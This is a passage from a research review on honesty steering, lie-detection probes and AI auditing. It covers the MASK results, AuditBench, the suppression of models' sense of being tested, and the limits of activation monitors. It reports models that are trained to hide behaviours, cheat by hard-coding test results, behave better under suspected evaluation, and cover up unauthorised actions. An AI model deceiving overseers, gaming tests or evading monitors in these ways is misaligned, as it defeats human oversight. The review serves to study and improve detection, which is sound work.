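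α(ℓ) = exp[ −(ℓ − μ)² / (2s²) ]

where μ is the middle layer and s sets how widely the effect spreads. In a model with 32 layers and s = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 get 0.14.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

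Steering a single layer made both Qwen models less honest, although it worked best on Mistral. Spreading the steering across layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's MASK score from 20.8 to 38.0 and beat both other settings on six of the seven models tested. It also beat LoRRA on the two models where Góral and colleagues compared them. Even the best scores were low, and the results are probably slightly inflated because the steering strengths were chosen on a quarter of MASK and the reported scores cover the whole benchmark.

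### Steering only the tokens that need it

The largest gains so far come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They found their honesty direction using 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The system prompt ends by telling the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes its own reply to each instruction, whereas some other recipes put the same true statement after both.

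A logistic regression on the average activation of each reply gives a direction and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. Herbster and colleagues compare three ways of using the direction and boundary at a single layer. Let p be a token's position along the direction.

- **Fixed:** add the same amount to every token.
- **Target:** if p is below m, move the token to a set point on the honest side. Otherwise leave it alone.
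- **Mirror:** if p is below m, add 2α(m − p). With α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

Suppose dishonest replies average −1, honest ones average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 1. The table uses the strengths the researchers chose for Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed method's strength is 4 times the gap between the two averages, the target method's is 36 standard deviations above the honest average, and the mirror method's is α = 4.

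| Position before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (typical dishonest token) | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.5 (just below the boundary) | 16.5 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 3 (typical honest token) | 19 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods push a dishonest token far beyond where honest tokens normally lie. But the target and mirror methods leave honest tokens unchanged, and the mirror method moves borderline tokens much less.

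The researchers tested the methods on 112 new scenarios like those used to find the direction, and a language model rated honesty from 0 to 100. They then applied the same settings to MASK without tuning them for it.

| Steering | Llama 3.3 70B, scenarios | Llama 3.3 70B, MASK | Qwen3.6-27B, scenarios | Qwen3.6-27B, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 53.6% | 31 | 63.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | 80 | 78.8% |
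| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 66 | 78.4% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 54 | 76.0% |

Evasion is unlikely to explain all of this, because scores rose steeply in the scenarios, where a model that leaves out its mistake counts as dishonest. Those scores remained below the 93 and 94 that the two models scored when simply instructed to be honest.

On MASK, the target method removed about 60% of Llama's dishonest answers. Herbster and colleagues contrast this with earlier Anthropic research, where steering removed only 15%. They attribute much of the difference to more specific training scenarios and a careful search for the best layer. Researchers have to repeat that search for each model, since the best layer was 26 of 80 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen.

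The results also depended on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When the researchers steered only the tokens Llama generated, it scored between 38 and 42 on the scenarios, and every method lost more than half of its gain. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts to answer. If so, the scenario results partly show that steering can make a model ignore an order to lie, which is a weaker effect than making it honest.

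### Lies that come from a game or from training

Three further tests on Llama 3.3 70B applied the same honesty direction to dishonesty with other causes. One was a version of Among Us, a game in which two impostors must deceive the other players. Without steering, the honest side won 49% of games. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors, the honest side won 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. But impostors can also lose because they play badly, and the target method lowered Llama's score on a general-knowledge exam by about 16 percentage points. The mirror method lowered it by only about 3 points, so its smaller increase in wins is better evidence that steering made the impostors more honest.

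Another test used AuditBench, in which an AI investigator tries to discover a behaviour that a model has been trained to have but not to confess. The investigator found the behaviour in 42–44% of cases without steering and in 35–39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. With the new tool, which let the investigator question the steered model, it succeeded in 83–91%. Here the hidden behaviour came from training, so the result can't be due to weakening an instruction in the prompt.

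For the last test, the researchers retrained Llama on risky financial data, which made it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the honesty direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. The direction therefore remained largely usable after retraining, and a developer might be able to find one in a trusted model and apply it to later versions. Steering only partly removed the wider bad behaviour. Retraining had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering lowered it to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method.

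## What steering disturbs and what it proves

Steering made several models more honest, but in Herbster and colleagues' scenarios a plain instruction to be honest worked better. Writing an instruction is also easier than steering and doesn't require access to activations. Developers therefore need to know what steering can do that a prompt can't, and what else it changes. Researchers also use steering as evidence that a direction represents the concept it is labeled with, but a change in the model's answers isn't enough to show this.

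### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. They used sets of 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

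3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer that is full of bridges but only loosely related to the request gets 2, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. An answer that just repeats "bridge" gets 0 for fluency and therefore 0 overall, so a method can't win by pushing until the text breaks down.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. The only method that changes activations and was competitive with them was ReFT-r1, a new method that trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. The ranking was different for detecting concepts, where the difference of means was among the best methods.

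Directions from sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. When they used labelled data to choose and name the directions, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning itself came second to prompting.

AxBench checks for only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, add tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests, among others. They used their 15-measure suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. They summarised the damage by putting eleven side effects on a common scale and averaging them.

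Every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method also had a larger average side effect. In that prompting method, a language model writes a short passage to put before the user's request. The activation method A-PSR, which trains a direction and varies its strength from token to token, beat prompting on AxBench's own measures. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but its average side effect was 0.12 on the common scale. Methods that compute a direction without training it against the model's output, such as the difference of means and linear artificial tomography, generally did more damage for the same gain.

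The average weights all eleven side effects equally, and some activation methods beat prompting on individual measures. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore prefer one of those methods.

### Different prompts, different damage

The side effects also depend on the prompts. The table shows them for the smaller Gemma model, with requests in English and with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score, on a scale from 0 to 2.

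| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
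| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering with the difference of means produced the concept equally well in every language, but it reduced the relevance and fluency of the model's output more than twice as much in other languages as in English. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss this difference.

Earlier research found steering unreliable. According to *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), Tan and colleagues (2024) showed that steering vectors are brittle when the prompts change, and Braun and colleagues (2025) showed that the geometry of the activations helps predict where steering will fail. An average gain can hide such failures. For example, if steering raises an honesty score by 3 points on seven of ten prompts and lowers it by 2 points on the other three, the average score still rises by 1.5 points.

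### What adjustable strength is good for

A prompt has no setting for strength. A developer can write "be very honest" instead of "be honest", but can't predict how much difference the extra word will make. With steering, the developer can raise the strength in small steps and stop when the side effects become too large. Yang and colleagues see this as the main remaining advantage of activation methods, because steering can produce stronger effects than prompting if the developer accepts the side effects. The difference of means also keeps much of its effect when it is computed from only a few examples.

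Steering is also useful where an instruction may fail or backfire. Researchers who want to see how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test can't just write "this is not a test", because that may make the model more likely to treat the prompt as one. A model trained to hide a behaviour may also ignore a request to confess, which is presumably why steering helped the AI investigator so much in the AuditBench experiment.

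Both comparisons with prompting used models from 2024 and concepts that the models had no reason to resist. They are good evidence about everyday control of a model's style or subject, but weaker evidence about getting a model to reveal something it hides.

### Forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They computed difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these directions reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They then steered each model with each of its working directions at five strengths, and a language model rated the answers for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

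Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. A typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many directions made answers either longer and more helpful in tone or shorter and plainer, whatever behaviour they were meant to change.

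Developers sometimes check whether a new direction will disturb something they want to protect, such as refusing harmful requests, by measuring the cosine between the two directions. They take a cosine near 0, which means the directions are almost perpendicular, as a sign of safety. This check is unreliable, partly because the cosine is the same whichever direction is steered, while the side effects can differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with side effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. The raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that refusals would stay intact.

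The researchers' own forecast is

side effect of steering i on behaviour j = r(j) · [ W v(i) ]

Here v(i) is the steering direction for behaviour i, and r(j) is a probe that detects behaviour j a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how the layers in between transform a change in the activations. Both the probes and W come from ordinary, unsteered text.

A small example shows how this allows opposite signs. Suppose the layers in between change nothing. Thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and admitting uncertainty has the steering direction (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (0.5, 1). The cosine between the two steering directions is 0.6. Steering towards thoroughness changes the uncertainty probe's output by (0.5, 1) · (1, 0) = 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty changes the thoroughness probe's output by (1, −1) · (0.6, 0.8) = −0.2.

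Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50–58%. The method was worse at predicting size. Some behaviours change a lot whatever the researcher steers, and a list of these was a better guide to the largest side effects than the forecast was. Compiling such a list takes many steering experiments, whereas the forecast needs at most about 2,000 unsteered answers. Ong and colleagues therefore suggest using the forecast to decide which behaviours to test, but it can't replace the tests.

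### Four kinds of evidence

Making a model more honest by adding an "honesty" direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to be honest. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment that support different conclusions about a direction.

| Evidence | Experiment | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Use the direction to classify new examples | The activations contain information that goes with the concept |
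| Manipulation | Add or subtract the direction | Changing the direction can change behaviour |
| Termination | Remove the direction and look for worse performance | The model needs the direction |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then put back only the direction | The direction is enough by itself |

Termination resembles studies of brain damage, and recovery resembles experiments in which geneticists restore a missing gene.

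The four tests can give different results for the same direction. Suppose a model stores whether a situation is pleasant in two places, *a* and *b*. Each is 1 for a pleasant situation and −1 for an unpleasant one, and the model says "pleasant" if *a* + *b* is above zero. A researcher can classify every situation correctly by reading *a*, and adding 3 to *a* makes the model say "pleasant" every time. But setting *a* to zero doesn't change the model's answers, because *b* is still there. If the researcher sets both to zero and then restores *a*, the right answers return. So *a* can control the model's answer and is enough to produce it, but the model doesn't need it.

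Zou and colleagues ran the first three kinds of experiment on their utility directions in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. For correlation, they tested how well each direction identified the more pleasant of two scenarios. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate classifier judged which continuation was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out of the activations and measured how much accuracy fell.

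Logistic regression classified best but hardly changed the continuations, while the difference of means did best overall. PCA also had a clear effect in all three experiments. Another direction, called Prompt Difference, did well on both correlation and manipulation, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss. The comparison did not include a recovery test, so it doesn't show that any of the directions is enough by itself.

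Many of the experiments on truth and honesty go no further than manipulating the model, and some push it very strongly. Herbster and colleagues' target method moved dishonest tokens far beyond the normal range of honest ones. An effect at that distance shows how the model behaves in an unusual state, which may not be how it chooses between honesty and lying without interference.

### A scholar in the year 1500

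Ghosh (2026) applied a removal test to truth directions in a November forum study, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. In character, the models accepted 41–89% of false statements that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the role. Truth probe readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

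Removing the truth directions removed only 0–13% of the character's effect on the model's answers. If the character changed the answers mainly by changing what the model represents as true, removing those directions should have removed most of the effect. Suppose a model accepts 5% of the statements normally and 65% in character. A 13% reduction would shrink that 60-point difference to about 52 points, so the model would still accept about 57% of the statements in character.

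Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the character came from training rather than a prompt.

The persona must therefore influence the answer mainly through something other than these directions. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A model might store the same judgement in several places, as in the example with a and b, or in a form that removing a direction doesn't erase. The experiment shows that the answers mostly don't depend on the directions the probes found, but they could still depend on the model's other representations of what is true.

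A lie detector can work without reading the cause of a model's answer, just as a barometer can forecast rain without producing it. But such a detector is less safe to rely on in new situations, because the answer could change while the reading stays the same. Steering depends more directly on finding the cause. If the model's answers mostly depend on something other than the truth direction, removing that direction won't prevent the falsehoods, and a developer could mistake a change in the probe's reading for a change in the model's behaviour.

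### Choosing directions for comparison

A researcher who claims that a direction works because it represents a particular concept has to show that other directions don't work as well. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. Luo and colleagues object that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They instead adjust the strength of every direction until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

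Σ p(token) · log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

where p is the unsteered probability of a token and q the steered one. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. Luo and colleagues kept the average between 0.09 and 0.11 for every direction.

One experiment used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B from pairs of answers. Steering with it shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. The table compares this shift with the effects of three sets of 320 control directions.

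| Control directions | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number with a larger effect than the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, but limited to the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 |
| Computed from the same pairs, with the two answers swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The purely random directions had 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average. A researcher who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would have attributed the real direction's entire effect to the concept. The real direction clearly beat the first two sets but narrowly failed the strict test against the third.

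That failure is hard to interpret, because swapping the answers at random doesn't always remove the concept. Suppose there are two pairs, with differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), so that the real direction is (3, 0). Swapping neither pair gives (3, 0), swapping both gives (−3, 0), and swapping one gives a perpendicular vector. One control in four is therefore identical to the direction it is meant to test. In the experiment, about a quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Those four were so similar to the real direction that their success is poor evidence that an unrelated direction would work as well.

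Having a larger effect than random directions doesn't identify the real direction either. Control directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one, more than 70 degrees away, had 73% of its effect on average. Many directions would pass the usual test, and the researcher could give each of them a label.

The second part of the full test looks at the questions on which steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions was −1.5, so steering clearly moved the model the wrong way on at least seven of them. The sycophancy direction failed this part against all three sets of controls. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French did pass the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers don't know how sensitive the second part is, so failing it doesn't prove that the sycophancy direction has no specific effect. The detailed comparison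 also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### Correcting the user or opposing the user

Even a direction that outperforms every control may be mislabeled. For example, a direction that makes a model contradict mistaken users could represent either factual correction or disagreement. Luo and colleagues distinguished the two by writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right.

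The experiment used two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the model had become more contrary. Only Qwen, under one of the scoring methods, did better with mistaken users without doing worse with correct ones.

When the models answered freely and people rated the answers, the results reversed. DeepSeek gave the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with other users. Qwen improved by less than 2 points. A researcher who had used only one kind of test would have drawn a conclusion about one of the models that didn't hold for the other kind of test.

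The honesty scenarios of Herbster and colleagues need a similar check. In each one, the model has made a mistake, so a direction for confessing would score just as well as a direction for honesty. Adding scenarios in which the user suspects a mistake but the model has made none would distinguish the two directions.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Safety tests can mislead if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic therefore tries to suppress this suspicion during safety tests and reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations that accompany the suspicion, push the activations away from them, and count how often the model misbehaves. In the tests described in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

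The natural explanation is that suspicion had been helping to prevent misbehavior, but the experiment is a manipulation and has the weaknesses described above. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test conversations normally and in 10% with the suspicion suppressed. If steering with random directions that disturb the model equally raises the rate to 4%, then at most 6 points of the 8-point increase could be due to suppressing suspicion. Those 6 points also have other possible explanations, and each needs its own check.

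| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The direction also represents caution, so suppressing it makes the model reckless | Suppress it in realistic situations where the model shows no suspicion. If misbehaviour rises as much there, suspicion is not the cause |
| The steered model no longer understands the scenario | Ask it factual questions about the scenario and give it harmless tasks in the same setting |
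| The direction represents something odd about the text, such as an implausible email | Compare realistic and clumsy versions of the same test, as well as texts that are odd for other reasons |

The first explanation is plausible because side effects are common. A test scenario usually contains both signs that it is artificial and an opportunity to do harm, so a direction computed from such scenarios could easily combine the two.

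Even if misbehaviour doesn't increase, the model might still behave worse outside a test. Other directions may still carry its suspicion that it is being tested, just as the scholar still gave false answers after the truth directions were removed. A drop in how often the model mentions a test isn't proof either, because what a model says and what it does can have different causes. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models and found that the directions that changed what the models said about their appetite for risk were largely separate from those that changed how much risk they took. A model could likewise stop writing "this looks like a test" and still act as if it were in one.

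A stronger experiment would both increase and decrease the suspicion, by several amounts. If suspicion restrains the model, misbehaviour should rise steadily as researchers suppress the suspicion and fall as they strengthen it, while steering along random directions at matched strength should have neither effect. Researchers could also remove the suspicion by rewriting the test to make it more realistic. If both methods increase the same kinds of misbehaviour, the increase is much less likely to be a side effect of the steering direction, because rewriting the test doesn't involve editing the activations directly.

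## Is a full understanding of the network needed?

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough for useful safety work. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. Researchers at Anthropic steered the model away from suspecting a test by subtracting a vector computed from a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of how the model came to suspect a test. Some of the rise could be a side effect of steering, as Nanda and colleagues also note, but this simple tool made the tests partly informative again.

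Other researchers think that developers can't safely rely on a lie detector until they know what it reads.

### Explaining a system at its own level

Zou and colleagues draw on the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different*, which argues that knowing a complex system's parts is not enough to explain its behaviour. Researchers also have to choose units that suit the phenomenon and look for rules that hold at that level. To study honesty, Zou and colleagues choose patterns of activity across many neurons as their units.

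They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because networks often keep working when researchers remove whole layers. If each layer performed one essential step of a procedure, removing it should ruin the result. But this resilience doesn't rule out circuits, because a network may contain backup parts that take over when others fail. Nanda and colleagues list this self-repair among the main obstacles to explaining networks. Self-repair makes circuits harder to find, since removing a part no longer shows what it normally does.

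*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the field should spend less on the search for mechanisms. It recommends the approach of *Representation Engineering*, which Dan Hendrycks co-authored. One of its arguments is that an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, can't be captured in the paragraph or so of explanation that a person can work with. If it could, a much smaller model would have been enough. Any summary short enough to grasp will therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

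The essay also cites a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

Both arguments also count against probes. A probe reduces millions of activations to one number, so it leaves out far more than a circuit diagram would. Small changes can ruin its accuracy too, as happened when von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers under the same character prompt. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. But forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, whereas a developer whose detector finds no lie may never learn whether the detector was right.

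### Testing an instrument that nobody can explain

Doctors have relied on tests that they did not understand. In 1906, August von Wassermann and colleagues introduced a blood test for syphilis, which they thought detected antibodies to the syphilis bacterium. Other researchers soon found that the test also worked with extracts of healthy tissue, so the explanation was wrong. Doctors kept using the test because they could check the results against what they knew about their patients. By doing so, they also learned that some people with other diseases, such as malaria, tested positive.

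Developers can validate a lie detector this way too. They fix the probe and its threshold, apply the probe to labelled answers it wasn't trained on, and count the errors. This works well where people can recognise the behaviour in the text, as with requests for help with cyberattacks.

Nanda and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want researchers to judge all interpretability methods by practical results. Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed with the progress. It now starts from a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then chooses a proxy task, where measurable results on today's models would show progress towards the goal. Researchers first try prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complex methods only if these fail. The task can still be about understanding.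 For example, researchers might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving, then test the prediction.

A method can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task differs from the goal, and to test on different kinds of data. For lie detection, this requires data that resembles the deception researchers are worried about.

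### Lies that nobody can label

The case for studying mechanisms begins with a lack of labelled lies. A developer may want to know whether a highly capable model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims while pretending to share its developers'. To measure how often a probe would catch this, the developer needs labelled lies from models that scheme well. But researchers can label a lie only if some method has already exposed it.

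Researchers test detectors on substitutes for real schemers, such as instructed lies and model organisms. Two probes could get the same score on every substitute and still give different results on a real schemer, and more tests on the substitutes would not show which probe was right.

People who know how an instrument works can predict how it will behave outside the range in which they tested it. If someone has tested a mercury thermometer only between 0 and 40 °C, the tests don't show how it will behave at −20 °C or −45 °C. But a person who knows that the thermometer relies on liquid mercury expanding, and that mercury freezes at about −39 °C, can trust it at −20 °C but not at −45 °C.

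*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) makes the general case that understanding a network's mechanisms can give greater assurance about how it will behave. To get that assurance for a lie detector, a developer would need to know what makes the network produce the signal that the probe reads, and whether the model could lie without producing it. If every deliberate falsehood depended on that signal, a low reading would be evidence that the model wasn't lying, even in ways no one had tested.

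Some people who work on top-down methods also co-wrote the paper. They include Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who led the work on the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey, whose teams have since moved away from seeking complete explanations. The disagreement is therefore more about whether researchers can obtain such knowledge soon enough than about whether it would be valuable.

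In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for mechanistic research and expressed optimism about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also gave reasons that have little to do with lies. The law requires some decisions to be explainable, and AI can predict the structure of proteins without giving biologists much insight into them. A detector that works for unknown reasons would not help with either problem.

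A mechanistic explanation has to be almost complete before it can rule anything out. Nanda and colleagues say that the main method for breaking activations into components still leaves a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing. A hidden aim might be represented in the part the method leaves out.

Researchers don't need to explain a whole network to learn something useful about one probe. For example, Ghosh's removal test showed that when models played a scholar in 1500, their false answers did not depend much on what the truth probes read, though it didn't show what the answers did depend on.

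### Raw activations or named features

Sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a few directions called features, allow a direct comparison between the two approaches. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A probe trained on these features might be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns than one trained on raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations.

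The comparison simulates a developer who tries several methods and picks the one that does best on validation data. It tests whether adding feature-based probes to the options improves the developer's results on new data. With up to 1,024 training examples, a feature-based probe did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average AUROC on new data. Including them also did not improve average results when there were very few examples or when one class was rare.

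The most relevant test for lie detection used eight tasks in which the new data differed from the training data. For instance, the researchers changed the language of the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Feature-based probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

The features did make it easier to see what a probe was using. In a task about finding the phrase "living room", one of the eight main features responded to mentions of living rooms, while another responded to objects used in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed text by 0.024. But the researchers could find similar problems in the data with simpler methods, without sparse autoencoders.

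Nanda and colleagues had also expected feature-based probes to work better on new kinds of data, but report that they mostly did not. They still find sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommend building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they want to detect.

These results show that a more interpretable probe isn't necessarily more reliable. They don't show that understanding the network's mechanisms is useless, because a list of named features doesn't explain how the network uses those features.

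### Giving an auditor access to the internals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's internals helps an AI agent discover what is wrong with the model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the versions not to confess to the behaviour.

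The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged any of the guesses to be right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without needing access to activations. The original honesty-steering tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

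Five tools, including steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, used the model's internals. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples of not confessing | Almost none |
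| Documents | Examples of not confessing, with confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples of not confessing, with confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

Access to internals therefore helped with the models that were easiest to investigate, and slightly hurt with models trained more strongly against confessing. Even with the easiest models, the best text-based tools did better than access to internals. For example, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best text-based tools.

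Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. When a model cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding. The honesty-steering tool misled the investigator because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

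Later tools have done better. Herbster and colleagues designed their honesty steering more carefully, and it roughly doubled an investigator's success rate on AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents written descriptions of a model's activations, and these agents outperformed the baselines on another auditing benchmark, sometimes without seeing any of the model's training data. The poor results in AuditBench were therefore partly due to the particular tools used. Neither of the later tools requires a full account of the network.

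The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's activity, while a problem that arises by accident could be more spread out.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts most of its effort into fully explaining neural networks. The team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how they interact. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

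The text a model writes is becoming less dependable as evidence of its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To investigate such incidents, Anthropic needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

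Building tools that translate activations into text has been more tractable than explaining a network completely. Monitoring activations can help catch problems that text monitors miss, but the team doesn't yet consider it reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A monitor can be useful as a second check even if it would be inadequate alone. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful actions, and an activation monitor catches 50, including four of the ten that the text monitor missed. Together they catch 94, although the activation monitor alone would miss half.

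Despite the change of priorities, Anthropic's team continues to study mechanisms. It does basic research on how models think and generalise, and looks for the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding a root cause requires only a partial explanation of the model.

### What different claims require

How much a developer needs to understand depends on what the detector is supposed to establish.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
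|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Someone should check this answer | The catch rate and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, in realistic use |
| Ranking | This answer is more likely to be a lie than that one | A high AUROC on similar answers, including cases that separate lying from its confounders |
| Auditing | This model has a hidden tendency to favour one company | Better results for investigators who have the tool, and independent confirmation of what they find |
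| Certifying | This model has no hidden aim | A low miss rate on models that are good at hiding their aims, or an explanation of why such models could not escape detection |

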